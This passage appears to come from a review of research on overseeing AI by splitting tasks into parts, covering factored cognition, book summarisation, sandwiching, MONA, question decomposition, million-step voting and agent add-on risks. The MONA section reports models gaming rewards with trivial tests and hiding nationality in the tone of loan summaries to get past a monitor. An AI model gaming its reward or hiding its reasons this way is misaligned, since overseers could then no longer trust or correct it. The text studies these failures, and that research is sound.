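Judging separate steps let only one false claim through, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The results with and without subclaims are too close to show that adding subclaims helped. Ought also chose the rules for combining estimates separately for each row, after seeing the data. With a different rule, the accuracy of the stepwise method fell to 55%. The choice of rule mattered because judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

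The individual mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting subclaims were that the critic emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Judges accepted the argument, but the critic was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims connected the excitement to the politics. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, so they could not point out the missing connection.

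Under one rule that Ought tried, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they didn't notice that key evidence was missing. This kind of error is hard to catch by checking parts, because the evidence on each page can be genuine. Somebody also has to check whether the conclusion needs evidence that isn't there.

True claims could fail because the evidence was too spread out. For example, a critic can make a film sound good over two paragraphs without clearly praising it in any one sentence. An expert limited to short quotations then has little to show the judge. Ought expected larger trees to help but did not test them.

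These arguments averaged about four steps, far fewer than the ones in the physics debates that had revealed obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that isolated judges can struggle even with short arguments, but not what happens as arguments get longer. Ought's employees wrote the claims and the arguments for them, and they knew what the experiment was for.

In 2020, Ought turned to Elicit, a tool for making forecasts. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) explains that human work was too expensive at the scale Ought wanted, and describes factored cognition as still unproven. But in *AMA*, a later question-and-answer session, Ought presented Elicit, by then an AI research assistant, as a form of factored cognition because its design relies on supervising the reasoning process, not just the result.

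### Summarising whole books

OpenAI's book project replaced most of the human workers with a language model. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, describe a version of GPT-3 that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. The books in its training set, mostly fiction, averaged more than 100,000. The method has four steps:

1. Software cuts the book into short passages.
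2. The model summarises each passage, using summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. Software joins a group of these summaries, typically 10 to 13, and the model summarises the group.
4. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

People wrote sample summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and it learned to produce the kind they preferred. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, this text consisted of other summaries, so people could rate an accurate summary of an inaccurate one highly. But they didn't have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that each item of data would have cost over 50 times as much if they had.

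People did have to read the books to judge the final summaries. Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries also scored 5 or 6, but on average the human summaries were much better.

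The summaries of whole books also scored much lower than the model's work on any of the subtasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from one level to the next. Omissions can accumulate too. If an important detail has an 80% chance of being kept in each round of summarising, it has only a 51% chance of being kept through three rounds. More training at the higher levels did not solve the problem. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level.

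Some errors came from missing context. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Keeping the parts lets a reader who doubts the proposal trace it back through the summaries to the original passage.

Tracing doesn't help with something the summaries leave out. Wu and colleagues give the example of resentment that builds up through many small details. Each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary, although the resentment is a major theme of the book. Every chapter summary could then deserve a good mark while the summary of the whole book missed the theme. The raters wouldn't notice, because none of them would see a text in which the theme was obvious.

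Newer models can read an entire novel at once, so they no longer need to split a book just to read it. But people can't read every book they want a model to summarise, so they still need a way to check the summaries.

### Testing non-experts against experts

The readers of those 40 books knew enough to tell whether the less demanding form of supervision had worked, and any test of oversight needs people who can do this. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, an experimental design built around this need. The name refers to the model's position between non-experts, who know less about a task than the model does, and experts, who know more.

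The non-experts get no help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. If the result is poor, the researchers change the method and try again. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or a medical textbook. Doctors would then assess the advice. The goal is a method that works the first time, because no expert will be available to grade a model that is better than every expert.

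Anthropic tried a simplified version in 2022. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered 100 exam questions, many of them on specialised subjects. Another group answered 100 questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. With the model's help, people scored about ten percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it.

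Each of these results comes from only four people. Anthropic left out a fifth person in each group who did better unaided than the model's best result. On the exam questions, this person scored 84%, compared with 57% for the other four. Leaving out someone who doesn't need the model makes sense, because that person can't act as a non-expert. But the exclusions show that whether a task suits sandwiching depends on who takes part.

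Participants could question the model however they liked and did not have to split the task into parts. The experiment therefore does not test decomposition, but researchers can use the same design to test it.

### Measuring which split helps

The most encouraging results for decomposition come from *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 wrote programs for difficult competition problems, and people repaired the ones that failed. Before a repair, a model could reorganise the program into smaller pieces, each with a description of its subtask. Software checked that the reorganised program gave the same outputs as the original on the test cases. The split was therefore meant to leave the faults in place and make them easier to find.

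Wen and colleagues measured how helpful a split was by watching what people achieved with it. They called this its assistive value:

η(A_d) = ∫₀ᵀ eval(A_dᵗ) dt

A_d is the program after splitting, A_dᵗ is the version a person has produced after working on it for time t, and eval is the share of test cases that this version passes. T is the length of the session. The integral adds up the program's quality over the session, so a split scores higher if the final program is better or if the person reaches it sooner.

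Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests until somebody fixes it, and all of them afterwards. In a 60-minute session, the assistive value is 10 × 0.4 + 50 × 1 = 54 if the repair takes 10 minutes, and 50 × 0.4 + 10 × 1 = 30 if it takes 50 minutes. The split with the faster repair was much more useful, although both sessions end with a program that passes all its tests.

To learn what made a split useful, the researchers had people repair differently split versions of the same programs and explain what had helped or hindered them. They selected five pairs of splits, each with one that had worked well and one that had not. A language model used these examples to criticise a new split, improve it, and choose the best of several versions.

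The study took 177 hours of work by 30 programmers. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international competitions. The other 19 could solve medium-level problems on a practice website but could rarely solve the hard ones. The table gives their results on 30 test problems.

| | Programs fully repaired without a split | Programs fully repaired with the learned split | Gain in speed |
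|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56.7% | 90% | 2.4 times |
| Non-experts | 30% | 63.3% | 3.3 times |

Wen and colleagues summarise this as solving 33.3% more problems, but the gain is 33.3 percentage points. With splitting, non-experts repaired more than twice as many programs, slightly more than experts did without it. The gain in speed is in the time needed to reach a given quality. For example, non-experts needed 12 minutes instead of 40 to get programs that passed 68% of their test cases on average. Most of the benefit came on hard problems, and splitting made little difference on problems that non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes without it.

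The researchers also tried a fixed rule that turned every loop and if-statement into a separate function. People did less well with it than with the learned splits, so having more pieces was not enough by itself. This is a reason to be cautious about fixed methods such as cutting a book into passages of similar length, although programs and novels may differ here.

Some of the best splits made it easier to notice what was missing. In one program, separate pieces handled two special cases, and people quickly realised that there should have been a third. Another program had one piece for a set of doors and another for a single door, which made it obvious that the program treated each door independently. In the problem, the doors affected one another, so people knew where to look for the fault. Ought's judges had trouble noticing missing evidence when they saw only one step. Wen's programmers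 could see the whole program and how its pieces fitted together, which may partly explain why they did so much better, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

People were bad at recognising a good split in advance. When Wen and colleagues showed them two splits of the same program and asked which would help more, they chose correctly 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 chose correctly 78.1% of the time after seeing examples from real repairs. In amplification, a person chooses the split, so if people judge splits equally badly in other tasks, an overseer who picks the split that looks clearest may gain nothing from the choice. Measuring how people perform with different splits would be safer, but this requires tasks where somebody can tell a good result from a bad one.

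Competition problems meet that requirement because they come with test cases. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that their non-experts were still fairly skilled programmers and that the study did not focus on subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that such errors could be a serious problem. In Xu and colleagues' study, the gardening subtasks left out the question of deception. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters who were given a model's split and draft answers corrected fewer of its mistakes. Wen's participants had good reason to look for faults because they were debugging programs that had all failed, whereas Shi's raters first had to suspect that there was a fault.

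## Experiments in which AI models work in small steps

Ought stopped splitting tasks among people partly because human work cost too much. Language models can do the parts far more cheaply, so researchers can now test decomposition on much longer tasks, including one with more than a million steps. Some experiments train a model on judgements of its individual steps. Others give each part of a task to a separate model call, with little other context.

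The tasks are still harmless, and most results are about accuracy. A few experiments also measure something closer to safety, such as whether a model games its reward without the overseer noticing or whether its written reasoning really explains its answer.

### Rewarding the steps

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward, and is adjusted to get higher rewards in future. If only the final answer is rewarded, the model can learn bad reasoning that happens to produce correct answers. Process supervision rewards the individual steps instead. Uesato and colleagues proposed it in 2022 for mathematical word problems, and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023. It appeals to people who work on oversight because a single step is often easier to check than the result of a long calculation.

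*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarding steps does not by itself prevent reward hacking (earning a high reward in a way the developers would not want). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a high reward at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it. The model therefore learns steps that look good to the overseer and also set up a high reward later, even in ways the overseer would object to. The planner that Mai and colleagues propose would also learn from the final result, so the same concern applies to it.

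By their definition, a reward hack is multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. This is a conjunctive dependency, like the one between a chosen flight and a payment card, and an overseer who looks at one step at a time can easily miss it.

Their method is called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because training adjusts each step to earn only that step's reward. The overseer sets that reward according to how useful the step is likely to be later, so the approval is non-myopic. The model can still learn long plans, but mainly ones whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

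Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose the step with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next two, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA trains the model to choose the step with the highest value of

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step and rᴬ is the overseer's approval.

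Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then write the program. A judge marks the tests, and the total reward is a tenth of this mark plus the share of the tests that the program passes. Thorough tests earn a mark of 0.9, but the program passes only 60% of them. Easy tests earn a mark of 0.8, and the program passes them all. With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning gives the thorough tests 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 and the easy tests 0.08 + 1 = 1.08, so it reinforces the easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the judge's mark alone, so it reinforces the thorough tests.

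Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent chooses a step, it has an incentive to influence the present situation and the rewards for that step, but not later situations or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to make a bad step look good, so MONA can't prevent a reward hack that takes only one step. A developer therefore has to choose steps that are short enough for the overseer to judge accurately (the judgement threshold) and too short to do unacceptable harm (the hazard threshold).

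### Code, loans and boxes

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

In one setting, a coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash read a problem description and wrote ten tests, and a fixed copy of the same model marked whether each test was valid and correct. The model then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers instructed it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

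After about 500 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was cheating. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, with the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, the MONA models earned less reward in training but did better on thorough tests they had never seen.

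In another setting, the model first summarised a fictional loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicants' finances indicated the right answer only 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

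Ordinary reinforcement learning beat that limit, although the monitor almost never found anything. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The summary for the Welsh woman mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the one for the English woman warned of "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA models scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made almost no difference.

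The researchers later found that they had accidentally reversed the monitor's reward in one experiment, so that mentioning nationality earned a bonus. The model still conveyed nationality only through tone. They suspect Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. A model can therefore learn to hide the reason for a decision even when nobody penalises it for giving the reason.

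The last setting was a game on a small grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. The researchers wanted it to push in only one, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to push a box in front of the camera and then put both boxes in the hole, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in one box.

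*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for a version of this game with a neural network. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent gamed its reward in 91.5% of cases and did what the researchers intended in 7.7%. After MONA, it gamed its reward in none and did what they intended in 99.9%. Heath re-ran a simpler version of the experiment but took these percentages from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so the percentages are not an independent replication.

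MONA also stopped reward gaming in an agent that gamed its reward every time at the start of training. The method's success in this case therefore can't be explained by the agent never discovering the trick.

These results are about unwanted behaviour, so they are more relevant to safety than a test of accuracy. But the researchers designed each setting so that a particular trick would be rewarded, and the tasks for language models had only two steps. They also had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, expecting ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to collude and keep prices low. The agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so the researchers could not test whether MONA would prevent collusion.

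### What the overseer can safely look at

With MONA, reward hacking can return if the overseer judges a step after seeing how it turned out, even though this might be expected to improve the overseer's judgment. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let that copy decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The model in training again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the fixed copy to make decisions that scored well.

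Farquhar and colleagues expect the same problem if the overseer consults a forecaster who is too good. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality in a summary and correctly predict that it will lead to a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders were confident. Approval therefore has to depend on whether the step seems good to an overseer who understands the reason for it and has not seen the results. This restriction is demanding because people often learn which plans work by trying them.

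It also makes the overseer's preferences very important. In the coding task, an easy test is still correct, so a judge that looked only at correctness would give it full marks. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the MONA model did not write easy tests anyway. Lindner thought the judge, a language model, probably gave slightly higher marks to thorough tests, although it was told only to check that tests were valid and correct. His team had not tried a judge without this preference.

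Filan pointed out that if both kinds of test earned the same mark, the result would depend on which kind the model tended to write first. Lindner replied that human judges would probably also find trivial tests a little odd, and that even a small preference is enough to steer training. This is plausible when the model writes ten copies of one test, but less certain for a very capable model, whose first step towards a reward hack might look just as good as an honest step.

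Filan also raised an objection that Richard Ngo had made in 2020. To approve a step, an overseer has to predict its consequences, and may get them wrong. For example, an overseer might approve an AI's opening paragraph for a book because the book seems likely to sell well, without realising that it will turn into propaganda for AI. Training that looks only one step ahead would then still reward a step towards a bad long-term result.

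A model can also cheat within a single step. In the coding task, it can write a program that lists the input of every test and returns the expected answer to each, without solving the problem. Lindner said this sometimes happened, though more often with ordinary reinforcement learning, and that the penalty for long programs discouraged it. He considers such cheating easier to detect and fix than a trick spread over many steps.

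The perfect approval in the box game came from an agent that already played as intended. Heath tried replacing it with the predictions of simple trained classifiers. The best run produced no reward hacking, but the agent did what the researchers intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to game its reward. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether a trained overseer would be safe.

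### What MONA costs in performance

The MONA models earned less reward than the others in both the coding and loan tasks. The other models got their extra reward from trivial tests in the coding task and from discrimination by nationality in the loan task. The MONA models also wrote better programs in the coding task.

MONA would reduce performance mainly on tasks where a strategy that nobody understands works well. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its moves, known as Move 37, at first looked like a blunder to top players. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Their experiments don't measure how much performance MONA would lose on tasks like this.

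They do prove two results about how well a model trained with MONA could perform. If the approval for each step equals the reward that an expert could expect to earn from there on, the model does at least as well as it would by copying the expert. If the approval reflects perfect play, the model plays perfectly. An overseer can therefore train a model that does better than the overseer would, but how much better depends on how well the overseer can judge steps.

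As a compromise, developers can have training look a few steps ahead. In the box game, a longer horizon generally improved performance but made reward hacking more likely. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to play well. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent learned to do it only at longer horizons. But outside a game, developers would seldom know how many steps a reward hack needs. Even a short horizon doesn't guarantee that an agent won't learn a reward hack, because it can take the first steps for some other reason and then be close enough to learn the rest.

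Farquhar and colleagues published MONA in January 2025 but did not recommend training the systems of the time with it, because the harm those systems could do was limited. They advised developers to try better monitoring first, and to consider MONA where even a low rate of hidden failures would be intolerable.

### Answering subquestions in isolation

The loan summaries show that a written step can look neutral while leaving out what decided the case. The same problem affects chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. People can use this text to check the model only if the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Earlier studies had found that models sometimes justify a biased answer without mentioning the bias, and sometimes give the same answer after researchers cut their reasoning short or put mistakes into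 it.

Separating the parts of a question can make the reasoning more faithful, according to Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. Their method closely resembles Ought's factored cognition, with a language model in place of the people:

1. The model reads a question and writes a list of subquestions.
2. It answers each subquestion in a fresh context, where it can't see the original question.
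3. It uses these answers to revise the list, and repeats the process until it has enough information.
4. It reads the original question with all the subquestions and their answers, and gives a final answer.

One test question was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The model can look up the size of each band separately and then compare the two. If the person asking has hinted that the answer is yes, the hint can't affect either count unless the model has copied it into a subquestion.

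The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning and with a version in which the model wrote and answered all the subquestions in one context. The model, an early relative of Claude, answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

| | Ordinary chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
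| Answers that changed when the reasoning contained an added mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contained a bias | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

Isolation lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points compared with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. It was still slightly more accurate than having the model answer without written reasoning, which was 79.7% accurate when the model had seen some examples first.

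In return, the final answer depended more on what the model had written. Adding a mistake to the written reasoning changed the answer more than three times as often as it did with ordinary reasoning. Biased prompts also had much less effect. This reduction seems to come from the isolation, because using subquestions in one context increased the effect of the bias.

A model's dependence on its written reasoning helps an overseer but can reduce accuracy, because a mistake in one subanswer is more likely to spoil the final answer. Such mistakes do no damage if the model ignores its written reasoning, but the text is then a poor guide to what the model is doing. Some drop in accuracy may therefore be hard to avoid, although missing context could also explain it.

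Even with isolation, two thirds of the model's answers stayed the same after a mistake was added to its reasoning. Some of those mistakes may not have mattered to the answer, so the model did not necessarily ignore its reasoning in all of these cases. The model also saw the original question when it chose the subquestions and when it combined the answers, so bias could enter at either point. Radhakrishnan and colleagues showed that isolation can make reasoning easier to check, but they did not test whether an overseer who checked it would catch harmful behaviour.

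Supervising a model's steps also requires the model to write them down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

### A million steps without an error

Isolation made answers to short questions less accurate, but it can make a very long calculation much more accurate if it allows each step to be checked. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so the 20 disks the researchers used required at least 1,048,575 moves.

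A model with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 37% chance of making 1,000 moves without a mistake. Its chance of making all 1,048,575 moves in the puzzle without one would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵. Lowering a single model's error rate enough to finish the puzzle would be very difficult, so Meyerson and colleagues used several separate model calls for each move and had them vote on it.

Each call received the strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It had to return the next move and the position that would result. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, then passed the new position to the next call. If each answer is right with probability p, and there is only one possible wrong answer, the chance that the right one wins is

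1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The system solves the whole puzzle only if the right answer wins at every move. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives these results:

| Lead needed to win (k) | Chance of choosing the wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error on a given move about a thousand times less likely, so the risk per move can fall faster than the number of moves grows. A lead of four votes would be enough for a puzzle a thousand times longer.

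The voting works best when each call makes only one move. If each call has to make many moves, the calls will rarely give matching answers, and few of the answers will be completely right. With an error rate of 1% per move, for example, a call that makes 1,000 moves would get all of them right about once in 23,000 attempts.

For the full run, the researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model from OpenAI, and required a lead of three votes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It did not need larger reasoning models, which would have cost thousands of dollars more.

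The formula assumes that errors are independent, but the researchers found some correlated errors. A few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Very long or badly formatted answers were often a sign that the model had become confused, so the system discarded them and asked again. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

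Voting makes the result worse if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Suppose the model chooses the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move 60% of the time. If a move needs a lead of three votes to win, the right move wins only 23% of the time. One move like this would probably have ruined the solution. The experiment shows that this puzzle had no such moves, but a less regular task might have many.

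Meyerson and colleagues say they tested how well models carry out a plan, not whether models can devise one. The puzzle was already divided into moves, and every call to a model included a working strategy. The researchers also knew the correct move at each step, which let them estimate the error rate before paying for the full run. In an appendix, they describe early tests in which models split multiplication problems themselves and vote on the split. They call the results promising, but leave open which important problems can be divided into steps this simple.

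They also argue that such systems could be safer. Each call receives little information and can affect very little, so developers can easily restrict and audit it. Collusion between separate calls would be harder, and small models may lack the dangerous abilities of large ones. These arguments are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them. Voting checks only whether each move follows the strategy, so a million accurate calls would have carried out a harmful strategy perfectly. Yudkowsky raised the same worry about amplification.

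### Tasks that suit several agents

Most work is not already divided into a million similar steps. An AI agent that is writing software or researching a question has to decide whether to hand part of the job to subagents, which are separate agents with their own contexts. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose basing this decision on how the task's steps depend on one another.

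They represent a completed task as a network in which each step is a point. An arrow runs from an earlier step to a later one if the later step would have gone significantly worse without the earlier one. Arrows that are the only connection between two regions of the network are called bridge edges, and they mark where a task can be divided.

Suppose an agent compares dozens of printers, chooses one, and then writes an email to order it. The email needs only the chosen printer's name from the search. The arrow from the choice to the email is therefore a bridge edge, and a subagent could write the email without reading any reviews. But in a large program, one function may depend on decisions the agent made in ten different files, so there may be no clean way to split the task.

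Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting a task at its bridge edges never increases the total amount of earlier text that the agents have to keep in view. The proof assumes that the whole network is known in advance, but in practice an agent has to predict the bridge edges while it works. The researchers therefore built SAIGE, a system that starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge edge. They compared it with a single agent and with three earlier systems that use subagents. The table gives the scores out of 100 for the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

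| Type of task | Single agent | Earlier systems with subagents | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in a computer terminal | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Writing a whole software library | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Researching and writing reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday office and personal tasks | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

On the two programming benchmarks, all three earlier systems did worse than a single agent. SAIGE avoided most of that loss but gained little or nothing over the single agent. On research and everyday tasks, dividing the work usually helped, and SAIGE did best. Results with another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, were similar, except that the single agent did slightly better than SAIGE on both programming benchmarks.

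On everyday tasks, SAIGE scored highest with up to four agents, at 71.8, compared with 62.5 with up to two and 64.0 with up to six. These tasks averaged 2.82 bridge edges, and cutting that many would leave nearly four parts. Letting subagents start further subagents lowered the score from 71.8 to 63.2 with three levels.

A missed dependency can stop the work completely. In one task, agents had to make the game Doom run on a simulated processor. The right settings for building the program depended on how the simulator arranged its memory, but the predicted split missed this. One agent kept changing settings that were not causing the problem, while another kept rebuilding the program and waiting for a version that worked. Subagents often got stuck in loops like this on the programming tasks. On research and everyday tasks, by contrast, single agents more often lost track of a long job and stopped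 before finishing it.

The evidence that bridge edges explain these differences is weaker than the evidence that the differences exist. Yuan and colleagues identified the true bridge edges by interpreting the records afterwards, and they publish detailed dependency maps for only two tasks. With DeepSeek, SAIGE scored 0.66 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of its predicted bridge edges that were real with the share of real ones it found. One of the earlier systems did about as well.

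The study measures whether agents finish their work, not whether they do harm, and the same split can improve one and worsen the other. An arrow in the network shows what a step needs to succeed, but two subtasks may need nothing from each other and still cause harm together. For example, if one agent books a £600 hotel and another books a £600 flight, both can do their jobs without communicating, but a traveller with £1,000 to spend will be £200 short.

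## Measurements of real agent tools and task records

Spera's theorem shows that two agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together, but it doesn't show how often this happens with the software people use. Three studies from 2026 give numbers, but each measures something different.

### Add-ons that pass inspection alone

Users of coding agents such as Claude Code can install skills, which are add-ons made of written instructions and sometimes code. The agent can use all its installed skills in the same session, so two skills that are harmless on their own may together give it a risky combination of abilities. *When Safe Skills Collide* measures how many pairs of skills in ClawHub, a public collection, could do this.

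The researchers downloaded 1,520 of the 5,128 add-ons listed there. They rechecked 286 that had failed to download and found that 269 were available, so the failures probably came more from their own software than from anything unusual about the add-ons. A scanner then searched each downloaded add-on's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the internet. The researchers had chosen ten combinations of these capabilities to forbid.

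The scanner found a forbidden combination of capabilities in 869 individual add-ons. The other 651 passed, and they form 651 × 650 ÷ 2 = 211,575 pairs. For each pair, the scanner pooled the capabilities of both add-ons and checked again. It flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%.

That figure is much too high as an estimate of risk, because the scanner reacts to words as well as to what the code does. The phrase "no API keys needed" in a description can make an add-on look as if it handles secret keys. To check the scanner, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label 50 of the add-ons. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model and the scanner scored only 0.03 on which add-ons could read files and 0.50 on which could send data over the internet. In 72% of the flagged pairs, the forbidden combination included both capabilities.

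The researchers therefore audited a sample of 200 hits, 20 for each forbidden combination. A hit is one pair of add-ons matching one combination, so a pair that matches three combinations produces three hits. Two AI models judged each sampled hit, then a person made the final decision, upholding the hit only if both add-ons really had the capabilities and a harmful use was plausible. After weighting each combination by how often it occurred, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of all hits are real (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

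The 18.2% figure is the one to trust, because somebody had looked at what the add-ons do. But it is a share of hits, whereas 22.25% is a share of pairs. Multiplying the two gives about 4% of pairs, or 8,600, if the hits for any one pair tend to be right or wrong together. An upper limit does not require that assumption. The scanner produced 78,878 hits, and 18.2% of them is about 14,400. Every risky pair must have at least one real hit, so if the 18.2% is right, at most 6.8% of pairs are risky in one of the ten ways.

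The audit relied on one person, who saw the models' verdicts before deciding. The models agreed with each other on 159 of the 200 hits, and the person accepted their verdict on all 159. Either the models were right every time or the person deferred to them, and the study's data can't distinguish the two. The most common combination accounts for 43% of all hits, but the audit sampled only 20 of its hits. The person upheld two of these, and upholding four would have raised the overall estimate to about 22.5%. The audit also covered only flagged pairs, so it can't show how many risky pairs the scanner missed.

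Even at a rate of 4% per pair, someone with many add-ons can have several risky pairs. Ten add-ons form 45 pairs, so ten drawn at random from the 651 would contain about 1.8 risky pairs on average. But people don't choose add-ons at random, and the study doesn't measure which ones they install together. It also assumes that nothing keeps the add-ons apart, although some systems isolate them or ask the user before one passes data to another. Even without such barriers, a risky pair does no harm until an agent combines the capabilities.

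*When Safe Skills Collide* proposes running the same check whenever a user installs an add-on. The check takes less than a millisecond and would examine the whole set of installed add-ons, as Spera's framework recommends. But if the warnings were only as accurate as the scanner's hits, about four in five would be false alarms, and many users would soon start dismissing them.

### Tasks that need several things at once

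Each forbidden combination is a conjunctive dependency. Spera estimated how common such dependencies are, whether or not anyone would forbid the result, and found at least one in 42.6% of 900 task records from two public benchmarks. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench, whose agents call several online services to complete a task, and 36.5% in TaskBench, which maps the tools each task needs.

Most of these dependencies may be ordinary. In Spera's travel example, an agent needs both a flight booking and a hotel booking before it can issue an itinerary, which nobody would want to forbid. Spera didn't count how many dependencies led to something forbidden, or how many were split between agents that would each have passed alone. He says the data do not show that any safety incident occurred.

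The figure does show that the structure the theorem describes is common. A safety check that assumes every result depends on one capability at a time would misdescribe more than a third of the tasks in each benchmark. Developers therefore have to examine what particular combinations of capabilities lead to.

The ToolBench percentage is less reliable than the TaskBench one, because TaskBench labels which tools depend on which, while Spera's software had to infer ToolBench's dependencies from the records. Two people labelled a tenth of the records by hand and largely agreed, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that people can recognise a conjunctive dependency, but it doesn't show how often the software agreed with them. Both benchmarks also concentrate on tasks that need several tools, so the share in everyday use could be much lower.

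Spera plans to repeat the analysis on two more benchmarks, and his March 2026 paper lists their results as pending. One of them, AgentBench, formally defines what some actions require, so it would allow a direct test of the software's accuracy.

Spera also found that a simple planner started steps before all their requirements were ready in 38.2% of the cases he tested. In the travel example, such a planner might book a flight as soon as it had found a price, without waiting for the visa check. Starting a step too early is closer to a real fault than the mere presence of a dependency, but the 38.2% figure needs checking. Spera says it comes from 280 ToolBench records, but his other figures imply that only about 237 ToolBench records contained a conjunctive dependency.

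### Updates that fail together

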